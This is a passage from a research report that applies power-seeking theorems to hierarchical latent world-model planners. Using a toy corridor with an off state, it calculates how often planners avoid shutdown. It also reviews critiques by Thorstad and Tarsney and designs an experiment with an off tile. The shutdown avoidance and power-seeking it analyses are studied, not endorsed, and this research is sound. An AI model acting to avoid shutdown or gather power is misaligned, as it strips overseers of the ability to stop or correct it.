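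They list the shared latent space as a limitation. In a comparison using the same data and training settings, *H-JEPA* reports that separate latent spaces nearly doubled the success rate of three-level planners in the maze but made little difference on PushT or in the four rooms.

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the upper level's search with imitation. Its upper network uses the current latent state to predict where a successful demonstration would be 25 steps later. It needs no goal image and doesn't compare possible actions. LeWorldModel then searches for actions that lead to the predicted state. On PushT tasks 75 steps long, this method raised the success rate from 4% to 92%.

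*WARP-JEPA* combines the two approaches. It keeps H-JEPA's world models but replaces most of the gradient search with networks that propose candidate plans (32 plans at the top level). These networks learn to imitate demonstrations and to find plans with low predicted costs. The planner executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On the three longer tasks, episodes ran about 10 to 19 times faster than with gradient search.

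### The corridor with two levels

Suppose the lower level looks four moves ahead, each step of the upper level spans five moves, and both score only the final state of each plan. By itself, the lower level compares only the off state with the fourth corridor cell, so it goes right with probability 0.5. Even if the upper level plans only one step ahead, it compares the off state with all nine rooms, so it goes right with probability 0.9.

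Theorem A.13 applies to the upper level just as it would to a single-level planner. The nine rooms provide nine copies of the off state, so the bound from Turner and Tadepalli is again 9/10 of every orbit. The same reservations apply because H-JEPA searches by gradient descent and scores plans by their distance from a goal image, and earlier sections showed that either can violate the theorem's conditions.

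When the upper level chooses a room, that room becomes the lower level's subgoal. The lower level can't reach it in four moves, but it goes right if it treats the fourth cell as closer to the room than the off state is. After one move it replans, and the room is now within reach. The machine therefore avoids shutdown nine times in ten, even though none of the lower level's plans at the fork included a room.

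The example exaggerates the mismatch, because H-JEPA would give the lower level enough moves to cover one upper-level step. But real hierarchies also have very different horizons at different levels. In the four-room task, the two-level version of *H-JEPA* plans up to 120 environment steps ahead at the top level and usually only 10 at the bottom. A short low-level horizon therefore does not limit how far ahead the whole system plans.

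Coarse steps can also strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown. A single-level planner that adds up rewards over ten moves goes right 74% of the time, partly because the four corridor cells count towards its score. If an upper level covers the same ten moves in two steps and adds up the rewards of the two states it predicts, going left counts the off state twice and going right counts the same room twice.

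These two results are copies of each other, so Theorem A.13 applies again and the probability of going right returns to 0.9. It stays at 0.9 for any discount rate and any number of five-move steps the planner adds up. With two-move steps, the second and fourth cells would count and the probability would fall back to 0.74. So a coarse model can favour staying on more strongly than a detailed one because it leaves out the journey to the rooms.

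### When the lower level can't follow

We can learn little about the lower level by counting over arbitrary goals, because its subgoals aren't arbitrary. In the corridor, nine out of ten subgoals are rooms. A user can change only the top-level goal, so the whole planner is retargetable only if a new goal changes the upper level's choice and the lower level carries out that choice.

Suppose the lower level always succeeds in reaching the off state when that is its subgoal, but goes right for only a fraction a of the room subgoals and otherwise goes left. The machine then goes right with probability

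$$P(\text{right})=0.9\,a.$$

If the lower level can follow subgoals for only three of the nine rooms, the machine shuts down 70% of the time, mostly because it fails to carry out plans to stay on.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that feedback from the lower level could help the upper level choose better subgoals. Suppose the upper level learns from this feedback to consider only the three rooms that the lower level can aim for. The upper level would then compare three rooms with one off state, and the robot would go right 75% of the time. An improvement meant to make the robot more reliable would therefore also make it much more likely to avoid shutdown.

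Poor subgoals are a problem in current systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a LeWorldModel without retraining the original. On PushT goals 50 steps away, success fell from 53% to 39%. When they replaced the upper level's subgoals with later states from a recording, success rose to 73%, so the lower level could follow good subgoals.

The trouble came from the upper level's search, which scored plans by their final state, although the robot acts on the first subgoal. Plans chosen this way had a final prediction error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for the macro-actions in the recordings, but their error in the first subgoal was 0.347, compared with 0.081. At the fork, an upper level with this fault could choose a room but give the lower level a subgoal that looks more like the off state.

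Caselli and colleagues got better results by keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training data. When the planner also fixed its sequence of subgoals at the start, success at 50 steps rose to 64%. At 75 steps, restricting the search while continuing to replan gave 33% success, compared with 18% for a single-level planner.

Such a restriction could also remove shutdown from the upper level's options. *H-JEPA* keeps each number in a macro-action within the middle 96% of its training values. If shutdowns are rare or missing in the recordings, the macro-action for shutting down may fall outside that range. In the corridor, the upper level would then compare only the nine rooms and go right regardless of the off state's reward, so it would no longer be retargetable with respect to shutdown.

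The gains from hierarchy are hard to compare between papers because the baselines differ so much. On 75-step PushT tasks, a single-level LeWorldModel succeeded 40% of the time in the H-JEPA tests, 18% in tests by Caselli and colleagues, and 4% in tests by Masip and colleagues. The three groups used different search settings and test procedures.

### Subgoals copied from demonstrations

The subgoal that FF-JEPA's upper level chooses at the fork depends on what the demonstrators did there. The upper level doesn't choose subgoals by utility and has no objective to permute, so Theorem A.13 doesn't apply to it.

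However, the demonstrators may have kept their options open. Suppose each has an arbitrary objective over the ten final states and pursues it perfectly. Nine in ten go right, so an upper level that samples subgoals in the same proportions also goes right 90% of the time. The theorem explains the demonstrators' choices, and the planner acquires the same tendency by copying them.

Selecting training data by outcome can strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown. Masip and colleagues trained only on successful episodes. If a robot that shuts down early fails its task, this filter removes every demonstration of early shutdown, and the trained robot always stays on. Demonstrations in which the robot switches itself off after each task could teach it to do the same. But a user can't redirect the robot after training with a new goal image, because its upper level doesn't take one.

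Planners that search can also depend heavily on the kind of recordings they learn from. In a separate maze experiment, *H-JEPA* reports 67% success when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks. Swapping the two data sets cut success to 2%. This gives designers a reason to train upper levels on recordings of purposeful behaviour, which probably contain few unplanned shutdowns.

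WARP-JEPA still uses predicted cost to choose among its proposals, so its objective matters more than it would with FF-JEPA's demonstrations alone. But it can choose only from those proposals. If they always covered all nine rooms but included the off state only one time in five, the planner would shut down 2% of the time instead of 10%.

Imitating demonstrations also has practical benefits. On PushT, *WARP-JEPA* found that gradient search reached a lower predicted cost than the learned proposals (16.9 compared with 73.7) but succeeded less often (42% of the time compared with 48%). Staying close to demonstrated behaviour probably stops the planner from exploiting errors in its world model, though it also narrows the set of outcomes.

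### Bottleneck subgoals

Bottleneck states are useful subgoals for many different final goals. For example, a robot has to pass through a doorway to reach anything in the next room, and it usually has to grasp a cup before it can put the cup anywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues showed how much a good intermediate target can help. They gave the single-level planner a hand-made picture of the arm grasping the object, followed by the picture of the final scene. Success rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. The world model could already predict the necessary movements well enough, but the planner could not find them when its only target was the final picture.

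In the corridor, the fourth cell is a bottleneck for all nine rooms. Suppose the upper level plans two steps of four moves each and scores only the final state. Whichever room it chooses, its first subgoal is the fourth cell. Nine out of ten final goals therefore produce the same subgoal, and someone who sees only that subgoal can't tell which room the machine is heading for.

A designer might want an upper level that proposes subgoals useful for many tasks. This objective is close to maximising POWER, Turner's measure of how well an agent can achieve a range of goals. The fourth cell has a POWER of 0.9 and the off state has 0.5. An upper level that had to choose between them before its goal was set would pick the fourth cell every time, whereas a planner given its goal first would pick the off state one time in ten.

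The same thing could happen if a designer saved only the most frequently used subgoals. The fourth cell is useful for 90% of goals and the off state for 10%, so a short list might leave out the off state. The machine would then stay on even when switching off would serve the user's goal better.

Neither H-JEPA nor HWM is designed to look for bottlenecks. Both learn from states sampled at fixed or random intervals along a recording. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods for discovering skills or subgoals could replace this sampling, so later systems may select bottlenecks more directly.

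### When the top level can't tell whether the machine is running

The upper levels of *H-JEPA* tend to discard details they can't predict over long periods. In the maze, they keep the robot's position but lose much of the information about its legs. This can help with planning. When a single-level planner measured distance to the goal in a two-level model's upper latent space, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 18% for an ordinary LeWorldModel.

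It is hard to predict whether an upper level would represent shutdown. Shutdown lasts a long time and strongly affects what happens next, which favors encoding it. But if people press the switch at unpredictable times, the upper level may be unable to predict shutdown and may discard it. Similarly, in the four-room task with a distracting dot that jumped to a random place about every 35 steps, the upper levels discarded the dot's position and kept the agent's.

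On varied videos of real robots, the basic training method failed more severely. According to *H-JEPA*, the encoder kept the background, which was easy to predict, and discarded the moving robot. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer the robot's actions from successive latent states.

Suppose the upper latent state in the corridor records only the agent's position, and the upper level has an extra option to stay at the fork for a five-move step. An agent that is switched off at the fork then has the same upper latent state as one that is waiting there. The upper level therefore distinguishes ten outcomes, the nine rooms and the fork, and it chooses the fork 10% of the time.

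The lower level must then choose between waiting and going left. Its own latent state may distinguish the two plans, but H-JEPA compares them in the upper latent space, where they tie. If the lower level breaks the tie with a coin toss each time it replans, it has a 99.9% chance of shutting itself down within ten decisions. In HWM, both levels share a latent space, so the plans would tie in this way only if the shared encoder lost the information that distinguishes them.

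Suppose a designer adds the missing information to the upper level, so that it can tell the off state from waiting at the fork. The upper level then distinguishes eleven outcomes and chooses the off state about 9% of the time. The first machine, which lacks this information, shuts down slightly more often, in about 10% of cases if it keeps replanning. But it does so when its objective favours staying at the fork, and no goal at its top level can make it prefer shutdown to waiting.

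## From a tendency across objectives to a prediction about one planner

The 9/10 figure for the corridor is a share of objectives, but a deployed planner has only one objective. Anyone with that objective, the world model and the search code can run the planner and see which way it goes. With the sampled rewards used at the start, a five-step planner goes right, and it would do so even if every other ordering of those rewards led to shutdown.

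The theorems are therefore useful only to someone who doesn't yet know the objective, or who can't tell how it will apply in a new situation. Some philosophers doubt that they are very useful even then. Their objections mostly concern superintelligent agents, and several lead to different conclusions when applied to a planner that minimises an explicit cost function.

The corridor calculations below are original to this report. Unless stated otherwise, the planner has an accurate model, searches exhaustively, scores only the final state and looks at least five steps ahead.

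### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems give little support to the claim that AI endangers humanity. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
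- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they don't argue for it at length.

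He also draws on work by J. Dmitri Gallow. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if one assumes little about an AI's designers, agents tend only to preserve their options and current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might even leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

The objection is sound but limited. A corridor agent that turns right stays in a room forever and harms nobody. But an operator who needs to stop a robot arm wants to know whether it will let itself be stopped, whether or not it would also seek wider power. Thorstad gives shutdown avoidance a role later in the argument, as a reply to the suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous machine. The charge of premise shifting therefore limits what can be concluded from a planner's avoiding the off state, but doesn't cast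 doubt on whether the planner avoids it.

### Designers don't draw goals at random

A more direct objection is that the theorems give equal weight to every permutation of an objective, while designers try to choose good objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most permutations of its values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

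Thorstad thinks that is often implausible. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Each extra crime available to him adds permutations of these values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

One can put the same point in numbers. Suppose a designer wants the corridor planner to shut down at the fork and gets the objective right with probability 1 − e. Otherwise something goes wrong and the ten final rewards end up in random order. The planner then avoids shutdown with probability

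$$P(\text{right})=0.9\,e.$$

If e is 5%, that is 4.5%. With 99 rooms it would be 4.95%, and with unlimited rooms 5%. Once there are a few outcomes, adding more makes almost no difference, so the result depends almost entirely on e, which one can't calculate from the theorems.

Counting does show which kind of failure is more likely. If a designer wanted the planner to enter the third room and made the same random mistakes, the planner would shut down by accident only 0.5% of the time. It is nine times as likely to keep running by accident when the designer wants it to shut down.

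Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He points out that the argument for danger also needs the premise that designers will find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that they have trained a default tendency out of a new agent. He doesn't defend this premise, and he says it is unclear how hard the problem will be. But he adds that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

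Thorstad expects a low e because language models understand human morality fairly well, so they needn't take a badly worded goal literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible reasons.

A chatbot's answers are weak evidence about what a capable agent would do. The example also doesn't carry over to a latent planner. Even if LeWorldModel predicted human suffering in perfect detail, the suffering wouldn't affect the choice of plan unless the goal image or a safety term happened to penalise it.

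That also weakens what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. He objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. That combination would be odd in a language model. In a latent planner, though, the world model and the cost function are separate parts, so engineers can improve the world model for years without changing the cost function. It is fair to object that today's latent planners are far from wise, since they mostly do simple tasks such as pushing blocks.

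### Goals that fit the training data

Designers rarely know a planner's objective completely. TD-MPC2, for example, uses a neural network to learn its reward function from data, so its reward estimates for unfamiliar situations are uncertain.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár addressed this problem in a 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

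The corridor gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a tester opens only three of the nine rooms and the planner shuts down, as intended. The off state must then be worth more than those three rooms. Later, all nine rooms are open. The off state beats three given rooms with probability 1/4 and all nine with probability 1/10, so the chance that the planner still shuts down is

$$\frac{1/10}{1/4}=40\%.$$

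It passed the test but will still avoid shutdown 60% of the time. In general, if k rooms were open during the test, the figure is (9 − k)/10.

| Rooms open in the test | Avoids shutdown with all nine open |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 8 | 10% |

If the tester opened nine rooms but the world contained 99, a planner that had passed the test would avoid shutdown 90% of the time. The number of outcomes therefore matters a lot here, unlike in the calculation with e, because the test rules out only the objectives that fail it.

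The weak point is the assumption that the untested rewards are independent of the tested ones. A reward network usually gives similar rewards to similar scenes. If the six new rooms look like the three old ones, a planner that ranked shutdown above the old rooms will probably rank it above the new ones too.

Thorstad makes a related point about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, one agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that many of the known cases involve very simple agents. Current latent planners are also simple agents, often trained on recordings of one task, so for now his argument gives little reason to expect them to avoid such mistakes.

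### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks whether an easy fix would remove the threat. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. All that happens there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything outside it, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

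Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, in which case designers can solve the problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad argues that, if so, counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour, since shutdown could also have been drawn as a large network of states.

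In the corridor, replacing the off state with 81 dream states cuts the chance of going right from 90% to 10%, because the planner now compares the nine rooms with 81 states instead of one.

For a latent planner, though, we can find out which reply is correct by counting how many dream states the encoder and the objective can distinguish. If all 81 share one latent state, the planner goes right 90% of the time, as before. If they form nine distinguishable groups, it goes right half the time. With a goal-image cost, the result depends on the share of goals that lie nearest to a dream state, which could be very small if the 81 states are bunched together.

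So the second reply weakens the theorems less than Thorstad suggests, at least for these planners, because we can count outcomes in the planner's own model instead of circles in a diagram. He is right that this requires studying the particular model.

The first reply also has practical relevance. Suppose a robot has a charging dock where its camera sees only a screen, and the robot controls the screen. A planner that scores predicted latent states could find a close match there for almost any goal picture, so it would go to the dock whatever the user asked for. It would be docile and useless, like the earlier planner with an oversized bonus for shutdown. This is an inference from how the cost function works, and a robot's encoder might well distinguish a cup from a picture of a cup.

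Thorstad's earlier paper proposes some less drastic fixes for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. An agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and ignore the act if that probability is below a threshold. In a latent planner this would be another guardrail, and search would tend to find the plans that the estimate gets wrong.

### Options that power can't rank

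Tarsney replaces Turner's MDPs with finite decision trees in which an agent has arbitrary utilities for the final outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He asks what an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated utilities would do, assuming only that the random process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never gives every outcome the same utility.

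He proves results for four ways of comparing two options:

| The more powerful option offers … | A random agent chooses it … |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | more often than not |
| every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in all directions | with probability 1 |
| the same as the first row, after relabelling outcomes | at least half the time |
| the same as the second row, after relabelling outcomes | more often than not |

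The corridor belongs in the third row, because relabelling turns the off state into one of the nine rooms. Real machines are often closer to the first row, since an operator can usually switch them off later too. If every room had its own off switch, a planner with a six-step horizon would lose nothing by going right first. Shutting down at once could at best tie with going right, so a planner that tosses a coin to break ties would shut down at once 5% of the time instead of 10%.

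But many pairs of options fit none of the rows. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options can predict the choices of random agents in the way he requires. His proof uses two options that offer different kinds of influence over the same n outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the rest equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/(n + 2), while the others have 1/(n + 2) each.

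Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent finds nine of them perfect and one worthless. The first option lets it eliminate the worthless outcome, for an expected utility of 1, while the second option gives only 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless gets 1/9 from the first option and 1/4 from the second. Neither kind of power is greater in general, because easy-to-please agents want protection from the worst outcome and hard-to-please agents want a better chance of the best one.

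If the ten utilities are instead independent and uniform, as in the corridor, an agent prefers to eliminate an outcome only if the sum of eight uniform draws exceeds 5. This happens 11% of the time, so the agent prefers the second option the other 89% of the time. This prediction depends on the assumed distribution of goals, and a different assumption would have reversed it.

The corridor illustrates Tarsney's result when the planner adds up rewards. Suppose it adds up five and breaks ties with a coin toss. If one state is worth 0 and the rest 1, it goes left 60% of the time, averaged over which state gets the 0. If one state is worth 1 and the rest 0, it goes right 90% of the time. No notion of power that ignores the planner's goals could predict both. The 58% calculated earlier for this planner assumes the uniform distribution, so it isn't reliable for someone who expects objectives that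 most states satisfy.

### Near-absolute power and the risk of failure

Tarsney thinks prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser likes absolute power at least as much as any other situation, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

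A planner that looks 25 steps ahead gains nothing from controlling the world in ten years, unless a terminal value or a higher-level planner extends its horizon.

Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how often an agent would seek power when it might fail and pay a high price. The corridor allows a small version of this calculation. Suppose going right fails with probability p, and failure leaves the agent in a state worth 0. A planner that maximises expected reward then goes right with probability

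$$P(\text{right})=0.9\,(1-p),$$

which is 45% when the odds of success are even.

Now suppose that failure means only that someone catches the agent and switches it off. Going right is then worth (1 − p)m + pr, where m is again the value of the best room and r the value of the off state. This is more than r whenever m is greater than r and there is any chance of success, so the planner goes right 90% of the time even if it expects to fail 99 times in 100. The risk of being switched off doesn't deter it, because it would be switched off anyway if it didn't go right.

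A planner whose world model predicts a single future for each plan can't weigh such odds. It treats the predicted success or failure as certain, so a small error in the model could switch it from complete caution to none.

Tarsney leaves aside agents that are averse to seeking power regardless of its consequences. Plain goal-image planners can't have this aversion, because their cost function depends only on the final state, not on how they reach it.

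### Resources and other agents

Another complaint is that an MDP treats each state of the world as indivisible, with no separate entries for energy, money or other agents. This may hide the reason that agents compete. In a real-time strategy game, players gain and lose buildings and armies, but their long-run possibilities depend mostly on a few resources, so players with very different plans fight over the same ones. Applying Turner's theorems requires already knowing which outcomes each action leaves open, and that list reflects resources only implicitly.

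We can add a battery and a second robot to the example by hand. Suppose the first robot can reach six of the nine rooms only with a charged battery. At the fourth cell, its POWER is 0.90 with the battery and 0.75 without it, which is the expected value of the best of three rooms. If the second robot takes the only battery, the first robot's POWER falls by 0.15.

They need not come into conflict, though. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and all would defer to anyone who asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. In the corridor, a robot needs the battery only if its favourite room is one of the six, which is true two-thirds of the time. Two robots with independent rewards both need it 44% of the time.

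A learned world model might capture the battery's role, but only if its training recordings show what happens without the battery. A model trained on recordings of one robot arm at an otherwise empty table contains no rivals, so it would not lead its planner to compete with anyone, though the planner could still avoid an off state.

### A cost that the planner really minimises

Turner himself raised one of the more serious objections in 2022, when he argued that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not pursue the reward it was trained on. Training uses reward to adjust the agent's network, but the finished network may pursue something else.

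Thorstad similarly distinguishes external optimisation, which concerns the function that training rewards, from internal optimisation, which concerns whatever the trained network optimises when it acts. The function that a large network optimises internally is hard to discover and may not exist.

A latent planner's objective can be read in its code. LeWorldModel is trained to predict accurately, but this training objective plays no direct part in choosing actions. The planner's objective is the distance to a goal image. A user can change that objective by swapping the image, without any retraining, whereas for most trained policies changing the objective is only a thought experiment.

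Turner's view of his own theorems has moved in the same direction. A critic had argued that studying optimal policies was misguided because the best policy for the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner replied that one should understand the simplified case first. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring him had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about the utilities an agent uses internally and the concepts in which it plans, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

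A latent planner is close to the agent he describes, because its cost function is an internal utility function and its latent states are the concepts in which it plans. The theorems therefore fit these planners better than they fit the reinforcement learning agents they originally seemed to describe, as long as one counts outcomes in the latent space and checks that the theorems' conditions hold there.

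Turner's objection applies again wherever a trained network replaces the explicit calculation, as in TD-MPC2's learned rewards, FF-JEPA's imitated subgoals and WARP-JEPA's learned proposals. Much of the recent work on latent planners replaces slow search with fast networks like these, so the theorems may fit faster planners less well.

### A test with an off tile

None of the experiments with latent planners described so far measured how often a planner avoids a shutdown it can foresee, or keeps its options open when its goal doesn't require doing so. The closest is probably the simulated humanoid experiment by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, but the humanoid is rewarded for staying upright, so it has a direct reason to avoid falling.

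A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. It could use two rooms connected by a door, like the Wall task on which Tian and colleagues tested their planners. One tile, against the dividing wall and away from the door, would switch the agent off for the rest of the trial. The experimenter would give the planner many goal pictures and record where the agent ends up.

The result would mean little without a baseline. Suppose there are 200 tiles, the encoder tracks only the agent's position, and each tile is equally likely to be the goal. The off tile is then the nearest match for one goal in 200, so geometry alone predicts that the planner will choose it for 0.5% of goals. A planner that chose it for 1% of goals would be choosing it twice as often as predicted, even though avoiding it for the other 99% would look like a strong aversion to shutdown. A better test would make one goal in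 ten a picture of the agent switched off. If the encoder can recognise that state, the planner would be predicted to choose the off tile for 10% of goals.

To get the baseline prediction for a given horizon, the experimenter would take every final state that the agent can actually reach in that many steps, encode its image, and count the goals for which the off state is nearest. Using real images keeps the world model's errors out of the baseline. Repeating the count with predicted latent states would then show how much of any difference from the baseline comes from those errors.

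Four things are worth varying, and the earlier calculations and experiments suggest what to expect:

| What varies | Settings | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Too short to get through the door, or long enough | Short-sighted planners shut down for some goals just behind the wall |
| Replanning | After every step, or after the whole plan | Frequent replanning leaves more agents at neither the goal nor the tile |
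| Shutdowns in the training data | None, 1% or 10% of recordings | With none, agents walk onto the tile whenever it is on their way |
| Look of the switched-off agent | Grey, or unchanged | If unchanged, the planner can't aim for shutdown as such |

Every trial with the shutdown tile should have a matching control in which the tile looks the same but does nothing. If a planner avoids both tiles equally, it is responding to the tile's appearance or position rather than avoiding shutdown.

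The number of goals also affects how precisely a test can estimate the rate. Many tests of latent planners use about 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 10%. With 1,000 goals, the standard error falls to about 1 point, which is enough to tell 10% from 15%.

The experimenter should also record which goals end in shutdown. A planner that shuts itself down for a tenth of its goal images is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense if nearly all of those images show the agent switched off. Another planner could have the same average shutdown rate but shut down equally often whatever the image shows, in which case its shutdowns are accidental.
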